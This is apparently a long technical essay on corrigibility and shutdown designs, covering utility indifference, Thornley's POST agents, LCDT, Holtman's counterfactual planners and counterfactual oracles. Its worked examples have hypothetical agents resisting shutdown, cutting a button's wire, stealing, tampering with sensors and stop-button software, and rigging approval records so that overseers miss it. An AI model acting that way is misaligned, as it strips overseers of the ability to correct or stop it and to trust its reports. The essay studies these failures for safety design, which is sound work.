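The ordinary agent barges and takes the short path. The path-specific agent takes the long one, because the short path leads nowhere when the person is held in place. The third agent sometimes barges by accident and then takes the short path, because the person is now in the river and the objective holds that new position fixed. It ignores the chance to move the person but still responds to where the person is. An agent with a rule against ever using the short path would not take it even after an accidental barge.

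The second experiment uses a simulated recommendation service by Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The system gets a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more active, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Twenty copies of the service ran for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps the best recommenders replaced the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty by serving people well.

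Over 100 repetitions, all three ways of estimating the natural development of tastes slowed the drift in users' tastes. Simulating a policy worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it also made the recommendations more accurate.

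The experiment supports the claim that ordinary training rewards changing people's tastes and that a path-specific objective removes this reward. It doesn't show that tastes are safe, since even random recommendations changed them, a side effect the objective was never meant to prevent. Designers must also draw the causal graph, observe things like beliefs, and decide which parts of the world are delicate, a choice that Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

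### Paying an agent to be indifferent

Another way to put the restriction into the utility function comes from work on the shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) presents the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

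Thornley proved in 2024 that this is hard. The agent in the proof can make a press of the button less likely, leave the button alone, or make a press more likely. It will try to prevent a press if it expects to do better without one, and try to cause a press if it expects to do better with one. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser does this because moving probability towards the better result always raises expected utility. Thornley derives the same behaviour from weaker assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what other options are available, and that it plans by predicting its later choices.

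He also assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has manipulated the button. This is an outcome-only condition like the one that fails in the door example. Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the theorem do without this assumption. He draws a comparison with his dog, who would rather eat something foul it has picked up but drops it when Thorstad asks.

An agent that meets all of Thornley's conditions will leave the button alone only if it expects to do equally well either way. The researcher Stuart Armstrong's idea of utility indifference, which Nate Soares and colleagues developed with him in *Corrigibility* (2015), is to make the two results equal by adding a payment. For each act a, let

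- x be the chance that somebody presses the button
- N be the expected utility of the agent's normal work if nobody does
- S be the expected utility of shutting down if somebody does.

Without a correction, the act's expected utility is (1 − x)N + xS. The correction adds N − S to the agent's utility whenever somebody presses the button. The expected utility becomes

(1 − x)N + x(S + N − S) = N

With the correction, the agent's expected utility no longer depends on the chance of a press. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, and the overseer will press the button with probability 0.3. The agent could prevent a press by giving up 1 unit of utility. Without the correction, leaving the button alone scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and preventing a press scores 9. With it, leaving the button alone scores 10 and preventing a press still scores 9, so the agent leaves the button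 alone. After a press, the correction no longer depends on what the agent does, so the agent still has its original reason to shut down.

An agent that was certain nobody would ever press the button would also rank its acts by N. The corrected agent therefore acts as if a press were impossible, although it believes the chance is 0.3 and needs accurate beliefs to calculate the payment. It would buy a ticket that costs 0.9 and pays 1 if nobody presses the button. The ticket is worth −0.2 on average, but the correction cancels the loss if someone presses the button. For the same reason, the agent won't spend anything on repairing a broken button. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent, one that lets its programmers correct or stop it, to tend to repair safety measures like this.

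"As if a press were impossible" has two meanings, as does "given that the agent takes both boxes" in Newcomb's problem. So far, N has been the agent's expected utility on learning that nobody presses the button. Suppose the agent can do safe work worth 12 or try a risky project that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 0, and the overseer will press the button if and only if the project fails. The agent then treats the absence of a press as evidence that the project succeeded, so N is 20 for the project and the agent chooses it.

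Designers can avoid this by using the expected utility under an intervention that stops the button from being pressed. The project still fails half the time and has an expected utility of 10, so the agent chooses the safe work. The utility added after a press must instead bring the agent's total up to what it would have been in the same circumstances if nobody had pressed the button, which is 0 for a failed project. Like a path-specific objective, this version of utility indifference depends on a counterfactual.

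### Thornley's agents

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley looks for a design that doesn't need such a finely adjusted payment. He gives up the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. His agent has preferences between possible lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, where a life ends when the agent shuts down. To lack a preference, in his sense, is to choose between two options at random. The result rests on these premises:

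- The agent also lacks a preference between two lotteries that have no possible length in common. Thornley derives this from the basic design and three further conditions.
- If it lacks a preference between some outcomes, it won't pay to make one of them more likely than another. Someone who has no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the spin.
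- Among lotteries over lives of one length, it maximises expected utility in the ordinary way.
- Its preferences are transitive, and exchanging part of a lottery for something it likes equally well makes no difference to it.
- Its training has settled how much a gain at one length counts against a gain at another.

Thornley proves that such an agent, when choosing between options with the same finite set of possible lengths, takes the one with the higher sum

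u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …

where each term is the option's expected utility given one possible length. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. The agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down.

His simplest example is an agent that wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of shutting down early. It makes 1 paperclip if it shuts down early and 3 if it shuts down late. Resisting would reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 10% but use up resources that could have made one paperclip, so the agent would make 0 if it shut down early and 2 if late. An ordinary agent expects 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 1.8 from resisting, so it resists. Thornley's agent allows shutdown, because that gives it one more paperclip whether it shuts down early or late.

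The same disregard makes the agent reckless. Suppose it can earn its user $1 by honest work or $2 by stealing, and will earn a further $100 if it is still running later. Honest work carries a 1% chance of early shutdown, and stealing a 99% chance. On average, honest work earns the user $100 and stealing earns $3. But the agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that the agent wouldn't resist shutdown, so people could shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

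The difference between learning and intervening matters here too. Shutting down late after resisting may be evidence that the agent is powerful. In another of Thornley's examples, the paperclip agent expects to make 10 paperclips if it resists and shuts down late. With equal weights on the two lengths, resisting scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so the agent resists. An agent that imagined someone else fixing its shutdown date would learn nothing about its power from a late shutdown, so it would not have this reason to resist. Thornley expects these cases to matter little in practice, partly because succeeding with few resources would be stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting.

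The premise about not paying is the most open to doubt. It is very plausible for someone who likes all the flavours equally, but less obvious for someone who can't compare two careers, since "I can't say which is better" doesn't imply "it isn't worth a dollar to influence which I get". Thornley wants to design an agent, though, so he needs the premise to be true of what developers train, not of every rational person.

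Thornley and four colleagues tested part of the design in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They trained simple agents in small grid worlds and reduced the reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length at random while still pursuing their goals effectively. This supports the claim that training can produce agents with no preference between lives of different lengths, at least when the agents are very simple. It is weaker evidence that a capable agent would refuse to give anything up for better odds of survival. Thorstad objects more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance, and that more evidence is needed to justify that loss.

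### When not caring and acting as if unable come apart

"LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory" suggested that LCDT's indifference to self-modification might be related to this work on indifference, and Holtman replied that it definitely was. But the designs don't all lead to the same acts. Take the agent whose work is worth 10, whose shutdown is worth 2, and whose overseer will press the button with probability 0.3. It could cut the wire that leads from the button or persuade the overseer not to press it, and either act would lower its utility by 1. Separately, someone offers it the ticket that costs 0.9 and pays 1 if it isn't shut down.

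| Agent | Persuades the overseer? | Cuts the wire? | Buys the ticket? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Utility indifference | No | No | Yes |
| LCDT | No | Yes | No |
| Path-specific, with shutdown as the delicate variable | No | No | No |

In the table, the LCDT agent's assumed prior is that it leaves the overseer alone. The path-specific agent's default is also to leave the overseer alone. One of Thornley's agents would match the last row if its training gave the two lengths weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

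The LCDT agent cuts the wire because it ignores its influence on the overseer's decision but not on what happens afterwards. In its planning model, the overseer has a fixed 0.3 chance of pressing the button, and cutting the wire is a good way to make a press harmless. The utility-indifferent agent is the only one that buys the ticket, because it acts as if a press can't happen. The LCDT and path-specific agents act as if a press may well happen and they can't change its probability, so they still prepare for it.

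"It doesn't care" is therefore too vague to settle whether LCDT expresses a value. An agent might not care whether an event happens, like the adviser that counts only quality. It might care about the event but be compensated for it, like the utility-indifferent agent. Or it might care about the event but disregard its own influence on it, as LCDT requires. Only the last kind of agent acts as it would if it sincerely believed it had no influence, and only if it uses the same default and probabilities as the false model.

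The utility function also has to change when the adviser learns something new. The adviser that valued approval won by flattery at 5.56 matched LCDT only while readers approved of flattery 90% of the time. If that rate fell to 70%, the adviser's score for flattery would drop from 6 to about 4.9. An LCDT adviser whose prior is certain of the plain report would still score flattery at 6, because in its planning model readers react as they would to a plain report. A rule that works out the reader's reaction to the default report can therefore replace the false model, but a fixed number can't.

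LCDT's defender can therefore adopt the value reading for problems like the adviser's and the door, without attributing a false belief to the agent. The agent then has to value its acts by comparison with a default that it may never choose. The reader's approval and the open door don't determine what that default should be, so somebody has to choose it, as with LCDT's prior.

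## Whether the altered world makes sense

The adviser's cut model is false, but it describes a world that could exist. Readers could decide whether to approve before they open the report, so that nothing in it affects their approval. Other cuts leave a planning model that matches no possible world, because the agent's act changes what someone is able to do, but in the model that person carries on as before.

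### The kite

Joe Collman raised the problem in the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. An LCDT agent is standing near someone who is flying a kite. It can remark on the weather or burn the kite, and its prior over its own action gives burning a probability of 0.1. To keep the numbers simple, assume that the owner goes on flying the kite as long as there is one. The agent's predictive model is then

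Burning → Kite → Flying

and the agent cuts the arrow from Kite to Flying. In the planning model, the owner goes on flying with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does. But the arrow from Burning to Kite remains, so burning certainly destroys the kite. If the agent considers burning it, the planning model gives a probability of 0.9 to the owner flying a kite that no longer exists.

Collman accepted that an agent can consistently suppose that somebody ignores its acts, since this only requires it to assume something strange about how that person thinks. Burning the kite is different because it removes one of the owner's options. He also thought such cases would be everywhere, since almost any act with consequences will change, at least slightly, what some people can do later. An LCDT agent would then have to either conclude that it can't affect anything or plan with a model that makes no sense.

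He added that whether the kite exists comes to depend on how someone drew the graph. The kite exists if and only if the agent didn't burn it, and if and only if the owner can fly it. A graph can put either fact first. Suppose the agent gains 1 unit of utility if the kite is gone and loses 0.2 by burning it. The owner's options count as part of the owner's decision, so the agent cuts the arrow that leads into them.

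| Graph before the cut | Chance that the kite survives burning | Score for burning | Score for leaving it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning → Kite → Owner's options | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | Burns it |
| Burning → Owner's options → Kite | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Leaves it |

Before the cut, both graphs give burning a score of 0.8 and leaving the kite a score of 0, so the cut alone produces the disagreement.

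The second graph seems to have the causal order wrong. If someone tied the owner's hands, the owner couldn't fly the kite but the kite would still exist. An experiment could therefore tell the two graphs apart, so the kite doesn't quite prove Collman's point. His other example is better. An agent is considering whether to delete itself, which would free some memory. One graph has an arrow straight from deletion to available memory. Another, more detailed graph puts the memory used by the agent's future self between the two. Both graphs are correct. The agent expects to gain memory if it uses the first graph. If it uses the second and the middle node counts as part of its future self, it cuts the arrow into that node and expects to gain nothing.

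### A model that always returns a score

Holtman replied that the kite model is weird but not contradictory. A causal model has a rule for each variable that gives its probabilities under every combination of its causes. The products of these probabilities always sum to 1, so the model will return an expected utility for any act, even after someone has cut arrows out of it. Holtman pictured the owner miming, making the right gestures and perhaps holding a string with nothing on the end. Collman agreed that such models are coherent in their own terms. He used "incoherent" to mean that they don't correspond to any distribution over real situations, and he worried that a garbage model would produce garbage decisions. Holtman shared that worry, but thought that the right kind of garbage model can suppress a dangerous incentive and leave the agent fairly good at its job.

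The score can also depend on numbers that no evidence could correct. Suppose an automatic camera photographs anything that looks like kite-flying, and each photograph is worth 1 to the agent. Burning the kite brings some other benefit worth 0.5, so in reality burning it is worth 0.5 and leaving it alone is worth 1. To score burning in the planning model, the agent needs a value for m, the chance that the camera would photograph a person miming kite-flying without a kite. That situation never arises, so the predictive model's forecasts are equally accurate whatever the value of m. The planning model scores burning at 0.5 + 0.9m and leaving the kite at 0.9, so the agent burns it if m is above about 0.44. Two agents with the same utility function and equally accurate forecasts could therefore act differently. In a system that learns its rules from data, m would come from extrapolating far beyond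 the data, a danger Holtman also mentions.

Hubinger was willing to accept the oddity. The agent learns with its uncut model, so the nonsense appears only while it is choosing. He asked what bad actions this would cause. He and Shimi mainly had in mind an agent that simulates HCH, an idealised human who can consult copies of themselves, and such an agent doesn't need to change anyone's options. Collman replied that its actions will change people's options anyway.

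Collman also tried a repair in which the agent places a forecast of everyone's future options directly after its own decision, treats this forecast as another agent, and works out the state of the world from it. The planning model would then be consistent, but the agent would expect its attempt to burn the kite to fail. He feared the repair would leave the agent thinking that most of its acts do almost nothing.

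### A different program in the same world

In discussing LCDT, Holtman drew on his broader method from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), which describes a range of agents that plan with an altered copy of their predictive model. In his main designs, the altered copy changes only the program running in the agent's computer. This is more believable than a person flying a missing kite, because a computer can easily run a different program.

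One of these designs has a stop button. When someone presses it, the real agent does nothing from then on. The agent also stops if it has run longer than a set time, or if its expected utility in the planning model rises above a ceiling, which Holtman treats as a sign that it is becoming too powerful. The planning model leaves out all three rules, so if someone presses the button there, the agent carries on working. The real agent therefore has no direct reason to prevent a press.

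The agent's work is worth 10, its overseer will press the button with probability 0.3, and it can prevent a press by giving up 1. In Holtman's planning model, leaving the button alone scores 10 and preventing a press scores 9, as with utility indifference. Unlike a utility-indifferent agent, Holtman's agent won't pay 0.9 for a ticket that pays 1 if nobody presses the button, because a press still has a probability of 0.3 in its planning model. But it would pay 0.9 for a ticket that pays 1 if it keeps running, because nothing ever stops it in that model.

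Another design has a terminal through which people can correct the agent's reward function, the rule that gives it points for what happens. Suppose the current function gives 1 point per paperclip. The agent can make 10 paperclips or use its first step to enter a new function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points at every step. An agent that plans with the true model enters the new function. It would even start a fight over the terminal with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman's planning model instead scores every future step by the function now on the terminal. In this model, entering the new function gains nothing and means giving up 10 paperclips, so the agent makes the paperclips. If people later change the function in reality, the agent builds a new planning model around the new function.

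Holtman discusses several failures that remain in these designs:

- The agent with a stop button might threaten people to make them help with its paperclips. The people in its planning model still think as real people do, so threats work better there if the agent first blocks their access to the button. The agent then has an indirect reason to block a button that, in its own planning model, does nothing.
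- The agent with a terminal doesn't care what signal the terminal sends, but it may still want the terminal for scrap metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of metal nearby.
- The people in that agent's planning model have a terminal that doesn't work. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, they end up physically attacking the agent because of this, which has complicated effects on what the agent does in reality.

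The third failure is the most relevant to the value of a coherent planning model. The people in the model react sensibly to a situation that differs from ours, so an agent might prepare for an attack that real people, whose terminal works, have no reason to make. Making the altered world possible therefore removes the kind of nonsense in the kite example, but it doesn't ensure that the best act in that world is good in ours.

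### Oracles that predict a world without their answers

The same trade-off appears with oracles, systems that only answer questions. If an oracle is rewarded for accurate predictions and people act on its answers, it has a reason to give self-fulfilling ones. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle to avoid this. A random "erasure event" occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and the oracle gets feedback only then. Its best policy is therefore always to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

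*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws this as a graph with two copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer in the actual world but not in the other copy. The oracle's reward depends only on that other copy, so it has no incentive to influence the actual world.

Holtman's version needs no real erasures. In his oracle's planning model, people always see a blank screen, while in reality they always see the answer. The oracle therefore has to predict how people behave after seeing a blank screen, with no records of that to learn from. Holtman suggests using records of times when people received an answer to some unrelated question, which would have told them just as little. He also repeats Armstrong and O'Rorke's warning that if people who see a blank screen routinely consult a second oracle, the first one will be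 predicting a world in which they have read the second one's answer.

Under the LCDT post, Holtman remarked that LCDT breaks the last link in a causal chain that leads to people's decisions, while a counterfactual oracle breaks the first. For an oracle, the chain is

Answer → Screen → Reader's decision → Outcome

LCDT would cut the arrow from Screen to Reader's decision, leaving the answer on the screen and a reader who doesn't react to it. Holtman's oracle cuts the arrow from Answer to Screen, so the reader reacts normally to a blank screen and everything further along the chain is consistent. The corresponding change in the kite example would cut the arrow from Burning to Kite. The model would be consistent, since the kite would survive and its owner would go on flying it, but the agent could no longer plan to burn anything. An oracle can still do its task with a model that leaves out all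 its effects, because it has to match an answer to an outcome and can do so by changing the answer, whereas most other tasks require an agent to change the outcome.

The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so its prediction can be wrong once people read it. In an experiment, Armstrong and O'Rorke gave each of 26 companies a fixed profit that it would earn if nobody saw the oracle's answer. If people did see the answer, the company's profit became 70% of that amount plus 60% of the oracle's prediction for it. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the oracle learns to predict 6, but once people have read this, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Over many rounds, the oracle's error fell towards zero when its answer was erased but not when people read it. The only prediction for this company that would come true after publication is 10.5, because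 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, thinks that assuming nobody reads an oracle's answer defeats the purpose of asking. People consult an oracle to act on its answer, and the assumption is false once someone has read it. Heitzig would rather ask what will happen after people have read the answer, but then more than one answer may be correct. For example, telling a founder and her investors that her company has a 10% chance of success might make that figure true, and so might telling them 90%. An oracle that picks one of the two is making a decision about her company, and it might come to pick whichever suits it.

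Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range or set of answers, determined by a rule that leaves the oracle no choice. The rule starts from what would happen if the oracle declined to answer, adds what would happen if it announced that, and continues until nothing new appears. For the company above, the successive predictions are 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5. If a higher announcement always leads to a higher profit, the oracle would therefore report the range from 6 to 10.5. The oracle needs no false model of how people react, but it can't give a single number, and people learn less from a range.

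### Errors in practice

Hubinger had asked what an LCDT agent would do wrong with an impossible model. The most general of Collman's several answers is that it will accept any amount of harm along a path it ignores in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere. Suppose an LCDT agent runs the traffic lights at a junction. Switching them off would save electricity worth 0.01, but it would also confuse the drivers and raise the chance of a crash from 0 to 0.5. The agent's utility function assigns −1,000 to a crash.

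| Option | Score on the predictive model | Score on the planning model |
|---|---|---|
| Lights on | 0 | 0 |
| Lights off | −499.99 | 0.01 |

The agent's prior is that it leaves the lights on, so the drivers in its planning model drive as if they could see the lights, and the agent switches them off. Raising the penalty for a crash to a million wouldn't change its choice, because the planning model gives a crash the same probability whether the lights are on or off. So a designer who notices that the agent is careless with people can't fix this by making it care more about what happens to them.

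Hubinger pointed out that an agent that only wants to match HCH's answer avoids this error, since it gains nothing from saving electricity. But Collman expected almost any other goal to lead to unacceptable behaviour, at least wherever an agent's side effects can hurt people.

Self-deletion is the same error with the agent's future self in place of the drivers. Say that the freed memory is worth 0.1 and that the agent's later work is worth 10. The agent knows that it will do no more work once it has deleted itself, so on the predictive model deletion scores 0.1 and carrying on scores 10. In the planning model, its future self does the work regardless, so deletion scores 10.1. (This is with the simpler of the two memory graphs. With the more detailed one, deletion has no advantage.)

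Holtman's agents can make a similar mistake. In their planning models, an agent's acts don't depend on what happens inside its computer, so the agent is mostly indifferent to the parts between the computer's inputs and outputs. If a sensor counts paperclips and sends the total to the computer, the agent might try to put a higher number straight into the computer's input and wreck the rest of the machine in the process, including the software for its stop button. Holtman's remedies include a cap on the reward for each step and alarms around the computer. If the agent could gain at most B by tampering, and the penalty for setting off an alarm is 200B, then even a plan with a 99% chance of avoiding the alarm has an expected penalty of 2B, which is more than the agent could gain.

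### Changing what a choice does

Collman's last objection is the most awkward for LCDT because the planning model can be coherent. Someone is about to press button A or button B. According to its planning model, the agent can't influence which one they press, but it can rewire the buttons so that B does what A used to do. The buttons aren't agents, so LCDT doesn't cut the agent's influence on them out of the model. The agent can therefore predict what a person will choose and then change what that choice causes.

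The adviser can do the same. Suppose readers approve or disapprove by pressing a button, and the adviser gets its 10 when the system records an approval. The adviser now has a third option: rigging the system to record approval whatever the reader decides. This takes so much effort that the report's quality is only −0.5. Rigging scores −0.5 + 10 = 9.5 on both models, because it doesn't work by influencing the reader.

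| Option | Quality | True model | Cut model, p = 0.5 | Cut model, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Flattering | 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Rigged | −0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Here p is the fixed probability of approval that the cut model takes from the adviser's prior. The adviser still prefers to flatter when it uses the true model. With the cut model, the plain report scores 3 + 10p, so the adviser prefers rigging whenever p is below 0.65. If the adviser's prior is that it will send the plain report, p is 0.5, so it rigs the system.

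A more accurate prior makes this worse. The plain report always beats the flattering one by 2 on the cut model, so an adviser that predicts itself correctly gives flattery a probability of zero. Its p is then 0.5 if it expects to send the plain report. If it expects to rig the system, p is the rate at which readers would approve of a report with a quality of −0.5, which is presumably below 0.65. Rigging wins in both cases, so the adviser's prior is correct only if it expects to rig the system. The cut was meant to make a flatterer honest, but when rigging is an option, the adviser writes a worse report than the flatterer did and also falsifies the reader's verdict.

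### Whether anyone would notice

Shimi hadn't considered such cases, and his first reaction was to class them as "myopic defection" instead of deception. The agent would have no motive to hide, so it would rewire the buttons openly during training, and the developers could correct it.

This reply works quite well at first for the rigged system. Rigging is worth as much to the adviser in training as in deployment, because the adviser's act affects the recorded approval without going through the reader or an overseer. The adviser will therefore rig the record in training even if it knows it is being trained. If half of all readers would disapprove, and the developers ask ten readers what they meant to press, the chance that every answer matches the record is about 0.1%. An LCDT adviser would do nothing to stop the developers from asking.

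Suppose the adviser could also rig the system by a second method, which changes the records a month later and leaves it with a report of quality −0.8. This method scores 9.2. The adviser had no reason to use it while the first method was available, but once the developers have trained the first one away, the second is the best remaining option, since a plain report scores only 8. The developers may well miss it, because they checked the records on the day. Collman's answer to Shimi is that if developers keep correcting the tricks they notice, only the ones they miss will remain, even if the agent has no motive to hide anything.

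How bad this is depends on whether correcting one trick teaches the system to avoid the others, and nobody in the discussion had evidence about that. In this example, the direct remedy is to give the adviser a utility function that counts what the reader decides, not what the system records. Rigging would then score −0.5 + 10p, which is always worse than the plain report. But developers who train a system on recorded approvals can base its rewards only on those records.

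## Whether a capable agent would keep the false model

The obvious complaint about LCDT was that a capable agent would no more hold on to it than to 2 + 2 = 5. Spelled out, the complaint has three premises:

1. A capable agent will find out that its planning model is false.
2. Finding this out gives it a reason to correct the model.
3. It is able to act on that reason.

If all three are true, the agent won't plan with the false model for long. LCDT would then lack reflective stability, meaning that an agent using it would choose to replace it.

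The complaint belongs to a line of argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Yudkowsky and their co-authors wanted an agent to accept shutdown and to pass this behaviour on to any system it builds and any altered version of itself. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky compared training an AI to accept correction with getting a system that has learned arithmetic to say that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. He thought training might achieve this on familiar problems but would very probably fail on unfamiliar ones. His version of the complaint is about what training produces, so it doesn't require the agent to notice or choose anything. An agent would keep a false model only if neither its own choices nor its training removed it.

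A false rule in a causal model does not spread as far as a false sum in arithmetic. Anyone who accepts both 2 + 2 = 5 and 2 + 2 = 4 can subtract one from the other to get 1 = 0, multiply by any number, and conclude that every number is zero. A causal model has a separate rule for each variable, so the adviser can replace the rule for the reader and still predict correctly what the page will look like. The error spreads to whatever the reader's decision affects, but only within the planning model.

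### Whether the agent finds the error

An LCDT agent has no missing arrows to discover, because its predictive model already contains all the arrows that its planning model lacks. The first premise matters more to a designer who would prefer the agent never to learn about those arrows. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes well with a wide enough range of changes must learn about them.

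In their setting, an agent makes a single decision that affects its payoff but not its environment. Someone changes the environment by intervening on its variables and tells the agent what has changed. Suppose the agent still chooses optimally after every "local" intervention, one that changes a variable without taking the others into account, and after every random mixture of them. Then an observer can use the agent's choices to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the choices are only nearly optimal, the observer gets an approximate model, and for small losses of utility the model's error grows in proportion to the loss.

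The proof relies on the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the agent is offered the ticket that costs 0.7 and pays 1 if a reader approves of somebody else's report. An experimenter announces that she will make the report flattering with probability m and will otherwise make the reader disapprove. Flattery wins approval 90% of the time, so the ticket pays with probability 0.9m, and an agent that bets well buys it when m is above about 0.78. Anyone who sees the agent switch at that point can recover the 90% figure by dividing 0.7 by 0.78. An agent that used 50% instead of 90% would never buy the ticket, and when m is 1 it would miss an average gain of 0.2.

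So an agent that bets well under all such changes has learned that flattery works, though perhaps only in a weak sense. Richens and Everitt show that its choices carry the same information as a causal model, but they don't show that it stores or consults one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that the meaning of "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

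The theorem also has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and if it falls short of the optimum, weak causal links may not show up in its choices. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision can't affect its environment. This restriction matters most here because LCDT cuts arrows on paths leading out of that decision. The theorem therefore implies that a robust adviser knows how readers react to other people's flattering reports, but not that it knows how they react to its own, though a capable agent could easily infer the second from the first. Richens and Everitt expected that others could extend the proof to decisions that affect the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title claims the result "even under mediation".

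Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal directly with an agent's influence on its surroundings. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps to complete in order, sometimes with a choice between two such sequences. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see all of it, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. Suppose that on every goal the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Its choices then determine the probability P of each result of each action, with an error of at most

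√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If readers approve of flattery with probability 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 for goals of up to 11 steps and at most 0.045 for goals of up to 101 steps. In an experiment, Richens and colleagues found that the error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals. They recovered accurate models even from agents much less competent than the theorem assumes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to further settings.

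The formula can also be used to infer an agent's competence from the error in its recovered model. Suppose an observer applies the method to an adviser's choices and recovers 0.5 for flattery when the true value is 0.9. With goals of up to 11 steps, an error of 0.4 is possible only if 1 − δ is at most about 0.11. This means that on at least one of those goals, the adviser succeeds at most about 11% as often as the best possible agent.

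The theorems infer a model from an agent's choices, but an LCDT agent believes one model and chooses by another. For example, it can forecast approval at 0.9 while choosing as if the figure were 0.5. The theorems therefore imply that such an agent can't be generally capable at tasks that involve influencing people, but not that it will correct itself. Shimi and Hubinger had already accepted that limit on its capability.

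Some agents don't need an accurate model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to be optimal at goals it must reach immediately after its first action, we can't learn anything useful about the probabilities from its choices. An adviser that cares only about the next verdict has to know that flattery works better than plain advice, but not how much better. This exception doesn't cover LCDT agents, because they can plan far ahead.

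### Whether the error gives it a reason

In the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a commenter argued that an agent able to build a causal model would use the same reasoning to see that a link belonged wherever LCDT had cut one. Shimi replied that the agent decides using only the copy of the model with the links cut, which doesn't record that the cuts are artificial. Hubinger replied to the same comment that the agent knows about the links but shouldn't care. Shimi's reply explains how the design keeps the agent from using what it knows, but only Hubinger's addresses whether the agent has a reason to use it.

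The agent accepts the planning model only as a basis for choosing, so it would need a practical reason to stop using it. If the model were a belief, its falsehood would be reason enough. The original adviser seems to have a practical reason, since it loses an average of 2 per report by using the false model. On the value reading, however, that isn't a loss by the adviser's own standards.

People often refuse to use means they know would work. A job applicant who won't lie about her degree may be sure that the lie would get her the job. Better evidence that such lies succeed gives her no new reason to tell one, and it would be odd to say she misunderstands cause and effect. So the second premise is false of some agents, and Hubinger can reasonably say that an LCDT agent could be one of them.

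But unlike an LCDT agent, the applicant can say what is wrong with lying, and she doesn't extend her refusal to harmless ways of influencing people, such as sending in an application. She would also turn down a pill that would make her a liar next week, because her honesty includes a concern for what she will do later, which an LCDT agent lacks.

### Whether it can act on the reason

An LCDT agent that considers giving up LCDT has to use LCDT to decide. Suppose the adviser still has ten reports to send and can rewrite itself as an ordinary adviser, with a penalty of 0.1 for doing so. On its predictive model, rewriting gains 2 on each report, for a net gain of 19.9. In its planning model, however, the ten reports are its own later decisions, so nothing it does now can change them. The only effect of rewriting in that model is the loss of 0.1, so the adviser does not rewrite itself.

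Hubinger argues that the agent would keep LCDT. He wrote that anyone who expects the agent to abandon LCDT has to show that LCDT itself would recommend this in some situation, and that LCDT prevents the agent from ever believing that self-modification will do anything. The argument shows that the agent wouldn't deliberately replace LCDT, even if it knew the figure of 19.9, so the designers don't have to keep the truth from it.

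Hubinger's conclusion that an agent that starts using LCDT shouldn't stop is too strong. The agent sees neither benefit nor harm in deciding differently, so any side benefit is enough to make it switch. Suppose a software update would replace the adviser's decision rule and also compress its files, freeing memory worth 0.1. The freed memory doesn't depend on any other decision, so installing the update scores 0.1 and declining scores 0. The adviser installs it, whatever the new decision rule is. This resembles the agent that deletes itself to free up disk space, except that the update leaves a different agent running.

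For the same reason, the adviser wouldn't give up even 0.01 to stop a fault or an intruder from changing its decision rule. A designer may welcome part of this, because an agent that doesn't defend its decision rule won't resist its developers retraining it. But the agent is just as indifferent to changes made by anyone else.

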